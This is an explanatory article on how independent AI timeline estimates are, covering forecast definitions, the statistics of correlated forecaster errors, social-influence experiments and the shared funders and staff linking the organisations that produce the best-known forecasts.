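# How independent are AI timeline estimates? Shared communities, funding and sources among forecasters

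## Who makes AI timeline estimates, and why their agreement is cited as evidence

An AI timeline estimate is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, given as a single date or a probability distribution over dates. Forecasters usually summarize a distribution by its median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Some estimates come from surveys of researchers or from online forecasting platforms, and others come from mathematical models or small teams of specialists. Government officials, investors and AI companies use these estimates to judge how much time they have.

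Most published AI timeline estimates have moved earlier since about 2020, and people often treat this shared shift as evidence in itself. They reason that if many forecasters using different methods reach similar answers, those answers are more likely to be right. This holds if the forecasters make their mistakes independently. But many of the people who publish timeline estimates read the same forums and reports, are paid by the same few funders and know one another, so they may also make the same mistakes. How far they do so is a separate question from whether their dates are right.

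### What the forecasters are forecasting

Forecasters most often estimate when one of three kinds of AI will arrive. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the term used in AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

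Estimates can differ by decades depending on which milestone a survey asks about. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' combined answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of "full automation of labour" only by 2116. AI Impacts defined full automation as the point at which, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and it told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as also requiring economic deployment, which would explain part of the gap, but the survey's definition did not require it. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too, so much of the 69-year gap seems to come from how respondents react to the phrasing.

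Similar dates can also mislead. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about HLMI in 2012 and 2013, but defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their respondents gave even odds of reaching it by 2040. The 2047 estimate in the AI Impacts survey was for a much more demanding event, so the closeness of the two dates doesn't show that expert opinion held steady over the decade.

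Forecasters also differ in which stage of a technology they try to date. Computer scientists tend to ask when a system with some ability will first exist, probably inside the company that built it, whereas economists tend to ask when its effects will show up in productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

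### Who produces the estimates

The AI Futures Project is a small team best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that it published in April 2025. The team avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Early in 2026 the project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

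The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave forecasts for two further milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all now expect it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and their probabilities that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They say the biggest single reason for the revision was a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

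In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published that same month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Metaculus is an online platform that combines predictions from many users. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many common definitions. Metaculus needs questions that can eventually be resolved, so it defines AGI more narrowly, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

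AI Impacts surveyed a different group in 2023: 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusual accuracy on questions that have since resolved, most of them geopolitical and short-term. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's working paper by Connacher Murphy and colleagues, most of the superforecasters earned the title in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and a minority qualified through Good Judgment Open, a continuous online forecasting tournament.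 The paper also cites research which found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. That is good evidence of skill, but the skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen if it does. The median expert's year was 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring an AI to outdo experts in the top 10% in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

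| Producer | Target | Latest median | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | AGI, on the platform's own criteria | about 2033 | early 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 2023 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, once most panelists agree that it exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

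The earliest date comes from a close-knit team, and the latest ones come from large panels of people who mostly have no tie to it. The table alone can't show that community ties explain this difference, because the estimates also differ in what they predict and when they were made. An automated researcher is narrower than a machine that beats experts at nearly all desk work, so one would expect it sooner. The AI Impacts figures are three years old, and the LEAP panelists answered half a year before METR's report.

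### From agreement to evidence

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check forecasts of its arrival against the outcome. This is a large part of why people in the field give agreement so much weight. Without the kind of track record a weather forecaster has, they mostly have to judge a timeline estimate by comparing it with other estimates.

In their summary, Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models have all shifted towards earlier dates. They write that the consistency of this shift across "independent methods" strengthens the signal, although they add that all the methods have significant limitations. Compute-centric models project the growth of computing power and estimate when there will be enough of it for human-level AI. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, gave a median of around 2050, and later analyses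 that feed newer trend data into such models give dates around 2030.

Their claim is about direction, and they are much more cautious about dates. In a table of signals, they rate the robustness of the shift as high and that of any specific timeline prediction as low. In a note to the table, they explain that these ratings concern the consistency and independence of a signal, not its accuracy in predicting a particular date. The high rating therefore depends partly on independence.

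Yet the fifth chapter of the same work, on the limits of current methods, says that forecasting communities and laboratories "share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors". The sentence appears in a discussion of how forecasts affect what they predict, since optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed up development. The passage does not estimate how strong the correlation might be.

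The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a survey and a compute model are different methods even if their makers know one another well. But using different methods helps here only if their errors are separate, which isn't guaranteed. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all watch the same product launches. If those launches make AI look closer to human ability than it is, estimates from all three groups will move in the same wrong direction at about the same time. That shift would count as only one piece of evidence, even though it appeared in all three sets of estimates.

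Sarma and colleagues apply this test to corporate spending. The firms that invest most in AI often have the boldest timelines, so they think forecasts and investment reinforce each other and can't count as independent confirmation. They are less strict about an "independent" European policy assessment, which they cite as a sign of convergence because it found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They describe that assessment as reviewing the same evidence, and their reference list gives RAND as its publisher.

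It may be a mistake to read too much into the exact wording, because language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text. People directed the work, checked the citations and revised the result. The report mentions that the drafts sometimes used terms inconsistently or overstated a source's confidence, and the loose use of "independent" could be left over from that. Still, its authors take responsibility for any remaining errors, and the idea appears in the summary, the ratings and the remark about the European assessment. The view is also common enough outside RAND to deserve an answer, whoever drafted the sentence.

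### The argument for discounting the agreement

The people in question form what can be called *the network*: researchers, forecasters and grantmakers who meet on the forums of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and of the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, and who have employers and funders in common. The most important funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The argument against taking their agreement at face value has three premises:

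1. The estimates come largely from this one network.
2. Membership of the network makes forecasters' errors correlated.
3. Correlated errors make agreement weaker evidence.

The most discussed forecasts seem to come largely from one network. The AI Futures Project belongs to it, and Cotra built her model for Open Philanthropy. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that compute-centric forecasting as a whole is a young field with few independent models and modellers. The large surveys seem to draw mostly on people outside the network, including the thousands of researchers who answered AI Impacts and most LEAP panelists, although people close to the network may run or pay for such studies.

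Another kind of selection is less visible. Some AI researchers think that machine abilities develop too unevenly for AGI to be a coherent threshold. They have no date to give, so any collection of dates will leave them out.

The premise about membership is the hardest of the three to establish. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This is evidence against herding, but it is weaker than it might seem, because forecasters can disagree widely and still err in the same direction. If one colleague says 2030, another says 2045, and AGI arrives in 2070, their dates are 15 years apart but both are far too early.

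Forecasters' errors may also be correlated for reasons unrelated to membership in the network, because outsiders read the same news about the same models. Showing that the network matters requires comparing its members with outsiders who had access to similar evidence. Superforecasters are the best comparison group so far. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters made forecasts alongside 89 experts.

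Hardly anyone disputes the statistical point that agreement is weaker evidence when forecasters' errors are correlated. Averaging helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it can't correct a mistake that everybody makes. How much weaker the evidence becomes is an open question, and the answer can be expressed as the number of fully independent forecasters to which a correlated group is equivalent. Agreement among sceptics needs the same scrutiny, including any agreement on a late date among superforecasters, who all came through a similar selection process.

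When five forecasters have all read the same report, a fifth estimate that matches the other four should tell a reader less than it would if they had worked independently. The estimates may still be right, and not too early, because people who rely on one another can all be relying on someone who is right. If METR's report is sound, the AI Futures authors did well to revise their dates together.

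## What independence means, and how correlation shrinks a crowd

Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2035. They may agree because AGI will arrive around then and both read the signs correctly, because both relied on the same report, or because both made the same mistake, with or without a common source. Only a shared mistake limits how much averaging can reduce error, though people tend to describe all three cases as a lack of independence.

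### Independence given the truth

Write T for the true arrival date and xᵢ for the date that forecaster i gives, so that the forecaster's error is eᵢ = xᵢ − T. Forecasters are independent in the relevant sense if, to someone who already knew T, one person's forecast would give no clue to anybody else's. In symbols:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | T) = p(x₁ | T) × … × p(xₙ | T)

Statisticians call this independence conditional on the truth. The condition matters because competent forecasters should make similar forecasts. Two good meteorologists will both predict warm days in July and cold ones in January, so over a year their forecasts will be strongly correlated because both follow the weather. Their errors, the differences between the forecast and actual temperatures, may still be independent.

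A shared source does harm only when it is wrong. If a report puts AGI four years too early and two forecasters adopt its date, both are four years too early, plus or minus their own errors. People with no sources in common may still err in the same direction. Becker (2018) points out in a doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, that common cognitive biases can lead a whole population to overestimate or underestimate a quantity.

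The dissertation also uses "conditionally independent" in another sense, in which two people who share an information source count as independent conditional on that shared information. Five forecasters who had all read one report could then count as independent, provided they made separate mistakes in interpreting it. They are not independent conditional on the truth, because any error in the report affects all five dates. Calling a set of forecasts conditionally independent is therefore ambiguous unless the condition is specified.

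### What averaging removes

A forecaster's error can have a part c that is common to the whole group and a part uᵢ that is private:

eᵢ = c + uᵢ

Assume for now that the group has no built-in tendency to guess early or late, that all its members are equally skilled, so that each error has the same variance σ², and that any two errors have the same correlation ρ. The common part then has variance ρσ² and the private part (1 − ρ)σ². When someone averages n forecasts, the private errors partly cancel, and their contribution shrinks to (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The common part is in every forecast, so it passes into the average at full size. The variance of the average is therefore

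ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. To express the loss as a number of people, one can ask how many independent forecasters, k, would produce an average with the same variance. Setting σ²/k equal to the expression above gives

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of forecasters. However many people join the group, it never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 5 forecasters | 50 forecasters | 500 forecasters | Ceiling |
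|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 33.6 | 83.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even small correlations between forecasters' errors greatly reduce how much information a large group provides. Nobody knows the error correlation among the 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but if it were only 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 20 independent forecasters.

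Clemen and Winkler (1985) give the general treatment of the problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They allow the errors to have any joint distribution, though they focus on the normal case, and show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When sources are positively dependent, the value of adding another can fall very rapidly. This result evidently surprised people, because a follow-up article was written to explain it intuitively. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* appeared in 1991.

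### Fifty forecasters, and five more

By the formula, fifty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 50/15.7, or about 3.2, independent forecasters. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research that gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for members of human crowds.

Adding five more equally skilled people from the same group raises the effective number of independent forecasters only from 3.18 to 3.20.

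Suppose instead that the five are just as skilled but come from an unrelated group, and that the correlation within their group is also 0.3. They count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent forecasters. Because their common error is unrelated to that of the fifty, the two effective numbers add up to about 5.5. A reader who already has fifty estimates from the network would learn far more from a few outsiders than from another fifty members, if the outsiders really are unrelated and know as much.

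### When the assumptions fail

The total of 5.5 depends on weighting the groups correctly. The best weights give the five outsiders about 42% of the weight, although they make up only 9% of the people. A simple average of all 55 dates would give them only that 9%, and the effective number would fall to 3.8. Many surveys weight everyone equally in this way, which wastes much of the benefit of including outsiders.

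The two groups' errors also have to be uncorrelated, which is unlikely when both follow the same product launches. If each outsider's error has a correlation of 0.1 with each insider's, the combined total drops from 5.5 to 4.3. At 0.3 it is back to 3.2, because the outsiders' errors are then as correlated with the insiders' as the insiders' are with each other.

Skill matters too. If the five outsiders' errors are typically twice as large as those of the fifty, they add only about 0.6 of an independent forecaster, measured at the insiders' level of skill. So independence isn't a reason to consult people who know little about the subject. If one forecaster is typically off by five years, another by ten, and their errors have a correlation above 0.5, the best weighted average of their dates gives the weaker forecaster a negative weight. The weaker forecaster exaggerates the error that both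 share, so the gap between their dates suggests which way to correct.

Real groups also contain clusters, such as colleagues who work on the same model, so the correlation varies between pairs. The formula still holds exactly for a simple average of equally skilled forecasters if ρ is taken as the average correlation between pairs.

The assumption of no bias leaves out the largest risk. If a whole group tends to guess b years too early, the expected squared error of its average is b² plus the variance given above, and increasing n doesn't reduce b. For an event that happens only once, this bias may be no different in practice from an unlucky shared error, since both move all the dates by the same amount. An outside group helps only if it doesn't have the same bias. Taking the median instead of the mean, as most published summaries do, limits the effect of a few extreme answers but doesn't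 remove b either.

### Why the forecasts can't reveal their own correlation

All of these calculations start from a known value of ρ. For timeline estimates nobody has one, and the estimates themselves can't supply it.

A common error moves every date by the same amount, so it cancels when a reader compares any two dates: xᵢ − xⱼ = uᵢ − uⱼ. The variance among the forecasts therefore measures only the private errors and is, on average, (1 − ρ)σ².

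The same list of fifty forecasts, centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, could come from either of two groups. In the first, the forecasters are independent and each is typically off by five years, so their average should be within a year or so of the truth, with a standard error of 0.7 years. In the second, each is typically off by ten years and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The spread is still five years, but the standard error of the average is 8.7 years.

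The same limit follows from an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem, set out by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average forecast and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between each forecast and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the forecasts around their own average. For example, forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2040 have a diversity of 16.7. If AGI arrives in 2036, the average individual error is 17.7 and the collective error is 1. If it arrives in 2045, they are 116.7 and 100. Diversity is the same in both cases, and it is the only one of the three that anyone can calculate before AGI arrives.

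Forecasters may therefore agree closely because they are all skilled or because they all share a large error. Contact between them can produce the second kind of agreement. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how this happens in a crowd that starts out biased. People who learn what others think move towards the more common answers, so the estimates bunch more tightly around the wrong value.

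Someone who wants to discount an agreement for correlation must therefore judge ρ. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* presents a model in which the combined forecast is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. In experiments reported by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) in *Assessing dependence*, experience with the variables and training in an assessment method each improved such judgements a little, as did averaging the results of several methods. But nobody can gain that kind of experience with the arrival of AGI.

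Researchers can estimate ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, once many questions have resolved, but the estimate depends on how they define an error. Spiro put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three language models from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. This probably overstates how much the models share, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Under that definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no information.

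When an event hasn't happened yet, evidence of whether forecasts are independent has to come from outside the spread of their dates. It helps to know how forecasters reached their dates, including whether some copied others. Comparing groups also helps, because a gap between two groups' averages can reveal an error shared within a group that neither group's own spread would show.

### Contact can also make forecasters better

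Forecasters who talk to one another can also exchange facts and catch mistakes. If this makes each of them more accurate, their average may improve even while their errors become more alike.

The variance formula allows for this, because it contains σ as well as ρ. Suppose that fifty forecasters are typically off by ten years, with an error correlation of 0.1. They are worth 8.5 independent forecasters, and their average has a standard error of 3.4 years. After a month of discussing the evidence, each is typically off by five years, but the correlation has risen to 0.3. They are now worth 3.2 independent forecasters, yet the standard error of their average has fallen to 2.8 years. The effective number can fall while the group improves because it is measured in forecasters of the group's current skill.

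Experiments have tested whether contact has this effect in practice, and their results conflict. Lorenz and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and ran twelve sessions of twelve people each. The students answered six questions about geography and crime in Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for coming close to the truth. For two of the questions they saw no one else's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everybody's answers.

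Students who saw other people's answers converged strongly and grew more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more person's answer on each side to be sure of bracketing it.

The crowd's average didn't get worse, despite the paper's title. In some conditions it improved slightly, though that may have been an accident of the design. The groups' typical guesses were too low, and the researchers showed people an average inflated by a few huge guesses, which pulled them upwards. By the diversity identity, if diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, the average individual must have become more accurate. But the group's agreement became a less useful signal. After the fifth round, the students agreed closely and were highly confident, but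 neither meant that their average was better than at the start.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that numbers alone had given people too little information. They put 16 factual questions to students in Pennsylvania, with 92 to 96 participants in each condition. Some worked alone throughout. Others answered alone, discussed the question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then answered again. Those who discussed the questions became significantly more accurate on 75% of them, while those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. But these scores measure individual accuracy, which can improve simply because people move towards the middle of their group, so the result doesn't establish that the group's combined estimate improved.

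Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested the combined estimate in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited people online, placed them in networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. Participants first answered alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In the decentralised networks, everyone had four connections.

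Over 13 trials with decentralised networks, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13. This seems to be because people whose first answers were more accurate revised less, which drew the others towards them. In networks where one person was connected to everybody else, the group's estimate was as likely to get worse as to get better.

The spread within the decentralised groups fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations, while the error of the mean fell by only 11%. Anyone who took the narrower spread as a measure of the group's new precision would have been badly overconfident. Becker and colleagues disagree with Lorenz and colleagues about whether contact improves the average, but both experiments suggest that agreement after contact makes a group look more reliable than it is.

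The gain doesn't always appear, either. Becker later ran a similar experiment on financial forecasting, in which individuals became more accurate but the group's average did not measurably improve, though he couldn't rule out an effect too weak to detect. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile such findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the outcome depends partly on how people's first answers are distributed. If a few answers are extremely high, giving some individuals extra influence tends to help, since it stops those answers from dominating the average. If the answers are more evenly spread, equal influence works better. Forecasts of the number of years until AGI look like the first case, because they can't be negative and some run to a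 century or more. However, the model picks the influential person at random, which isn't how prominent forecasters gain their influence.

In all of these laboratory studies, people committed to an answer before they saw anyone else's, so the researchers could tell what contact with other people's answers had changed. Readers of a published timeline estimate usually see only the answer the forecaster gave after such contact and have no earlier one to compare it with.

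The evidence closest to real forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, alone but with access to the distribution of others' forecasts, or in teams of up to 25 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). It scored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, which here ran from 0 (perfect) to 2.

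In the first year, teams did best and people who worked alone did worst. Among volunteers trained in probability, forecasts made in a question's final week scored 0.29 for those working alone, 0.23 for those who could see the crowd's forecasts and 0.19 for team members (lower is better). Teams beat individuals again in the second year. Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results strongly contradict the expectation that independent forecasters would do best.

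This is the best evidence that contact helps forecasters, but the scores are again averages of individual accuracy. They don't show whether combining a team's forecasts would beat combining those of the same number of people working separately. Team members also received extra training in how to work together. The questions stayed open for about a hundred days on average, so people found out fairly soon when they had been wrong.

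One question from the first year asked whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The teams still did better over the year's 85 questions, so one miss is weak evidence against their method. But the date of AGI is a single question, so a group that shares an error about it can't average that error out over other questions.

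## Shared funders, shared employers and who joins the field

Comparing the dates can't reveal an error that forecasters share, so the search for one has to start with the forecasters. Funding is the easiest connection to trace because many grantmakers and charities publish what they give and receive. According to their records, a single funder supports most of the organisations behind the best-known timeline estimates. It is much harder to establish what effect this has on the estimates.

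### Who pays for the forecasts

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made most of these grants, mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table adds up the payments listed by the funder, the recipients or a public database, so it may miss some.

| Organisation | Role in timeline forecasting | Total from Coefficient Giving | First payment |
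|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data on trends in AI | $47.8 million | June 2022 |
| RAND | Review of AGI forecasts | $34.5 million | April 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 2022 tournament and LEAP | $17.7 million | December 2022 |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | $11.9 million | July 2019 |
| AI Impacts | Surveys of AI researchers | $1.5 million | 2016 |
| METR | Measurements of AI abilities | none found | |
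| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027* and timeline models | none found | |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, data and other drivers of AI progress, depends the most on Coefficient Giving. Its *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and about 96% of the money with a stated amount comes from Coefficient Giving. Nearly half of that came in one payment of $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also does contract work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says it cares deeply about being free to publish what it believes, whoever paid for the research.

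The Forecasting Research Institute received $10.1 million in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Longterm Wiki, an online database that copies grant records, lists an earlier $6.3 million under *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a further $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts that closely matches the description of LEAP.

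Open Philanthropy's grant lists show smaller totals for Metaculus and AI Impacts. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave AI Impacts $345,000 for an expert survey, according to *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey that autumn, so this money presumably helped pay for it.

Much of RAND's total had little to do with AGI forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 that went partly to a graduate school and a centre for the study of China. Gifts of $5.5 million and $2.5 million supported a training programme and a research fund. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists another $10 million for AI evaluation and testing. The gift most closely related to AGI forecasts was $6 million to RAND's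 Technology and Security Policy Center.

RAND's review of AGI forecasts came from its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Sarma and colleagues say that operating income and philanthropic gifts paid for the work, and that donors have no influence over RAND's findings. RAND as a whole could easily survive without these donors, since about three quarters of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year came from American government agencies, based on the figures in its *How We're Funded*. A centre within RAND may depend on its donors far more than RAND does.

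METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its donors. Its first large funding came from the Audacious Project, a collective housed at TED whose members include the Gates Foundation. METR's other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It was once open to employee donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding, according to *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. METR still relies on free access to the companies' models. It also began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2022, so its separation from that funder is recent.

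The AI Futures Project says most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor", whom it doesn't name. In 2025 the fund granted it $1.5 million and pledged to match up to $500,000 from others, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's grant table. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded that round.

Between them, Tallinn and Coefficient Giving have supported all seven organisations in the table. Tallinn's fund has supported METR, Epoch and the AI Futures Project, and RAND lists him as a donor. The expert survey, the forecasting platform and the compute models, which Sarma and colleagues treat as independent methods, also share a funder in Open Philanthropy, where Cotra built her model.

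But paying for a survey is different from paying the people who answer it. Few of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey are likely to have had any reason to please Coefficient Giving, and most probably didn't know who had paid. The funder could affect their answers only through the organisers, who choose the questions and the wording. That influence matters because the survey's dates depended so much on the phrasing, but it is still much weaker than the influence a funder might have over a small team that relies on its grants and publishes its own dates.

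### Who has worked where

Staff have moved between these organisations too. Cotra, who wrote the best-known compute model, now works at METR, whose measurements many forecasters use. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later directed its AI strategy, used to advise METR without pay. METR therefore had personal ties to Open Philanthropy, the network's main funder, though METR names no grant from it. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

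The AI Futures Project draws its staff from a small community. Kokotajlo came from OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Nicole Sanna had worked at EA Funds, an effective altruist grantmaker, and at Sentinel Bio, which has funded Epoch. Lifland co-founded Sage, which makes forecasting tools and AI demonstrations. Sage received two grants of $550,000 from Open Philanthropy, the closest thing to a financial tie between that funder and the AI Futures team.

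RAND consulted some of the same people. Sarma and colleagues thank twenty people for feedback, including Cotra, Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did. Most of the twenty aren't known for AI timelines. The list is good evidence that the authors heard from both the network and a prominent critic of its views, but it can't show whose comments changed the text.

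### What money could do to an estimate

A funder and its grantees could end up with similar timeline estimates in at least four ways. The funder could choose people who already hold its view, or steer research towards certain questions. It could make agreement good for a career without asking for it. Or both sides could have found the same arguments convincing, in which case the funder hasn't distorted anything. Grant records can't separate these explanations, because all of them would produce the same records.

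Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that the funder had enough money but too few opportunities that looked valuable for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Choosing grantees on that basis filters them by mission. Somebody who expects AGI in 2120 can pass the filter, but is less likely to propose such a project or to make it sound urgent. The evidence is thin, though, because Muehlhauser was discussing right-of-centre policy groups, and forecasters may face a different standard.

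The funder has paid people to explain why it might be wrong, which is evidence against the idea that it selects people by their views. It awarded the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize for its account of the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the experts were. It also gave the institute $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about the risk. Comparing the dates forecast by successful and rejected applicants would be more informative, but no such comparison seems to be public.

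Some grant evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund belong to the same circle as the applicants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists evaluators including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, where Larsen used to work, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on the AI Futures Project's timelines. The round had three tracks, so any one of these evaluators may have had no say over that project's grant.

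This grant can't have produced Kokotajlo's view, because he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in 2021, and the fund made its award in 2025. The evaluators may have chosen the team because they shared its outlook, because its earlier scenario had held up well, or for both reasons.

There is much better evidence that funders influence which questions people study, because funders say so when they announce grants. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $188,558 for ["worldview investigations"](#) related to AI.

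Open Philanthropy uses the term "worldview investigations" for research into the large questions that shape its giving, as in its record *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations*. It gave Metaculus $5.5 million in 2022, saying it expected better tools for planning in areas such as extreme risks from AI (Good Ventures, *Metaculus — Platform Development*).

It is less clear that funders' choice of questions changes anyone's timeline estimate. A funder that pays for many studies of AGI and few of, for example, how slowly firms adopt new software will leave the case for early dates better developed than the case against them. Sarma and colleagues think the field draws on too narrow a set of methods and disciplines, and they would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. But funders have also chosen to pay for large surveys of outsiders, which have produced some of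 the estimates that put AGI furthest in the future.

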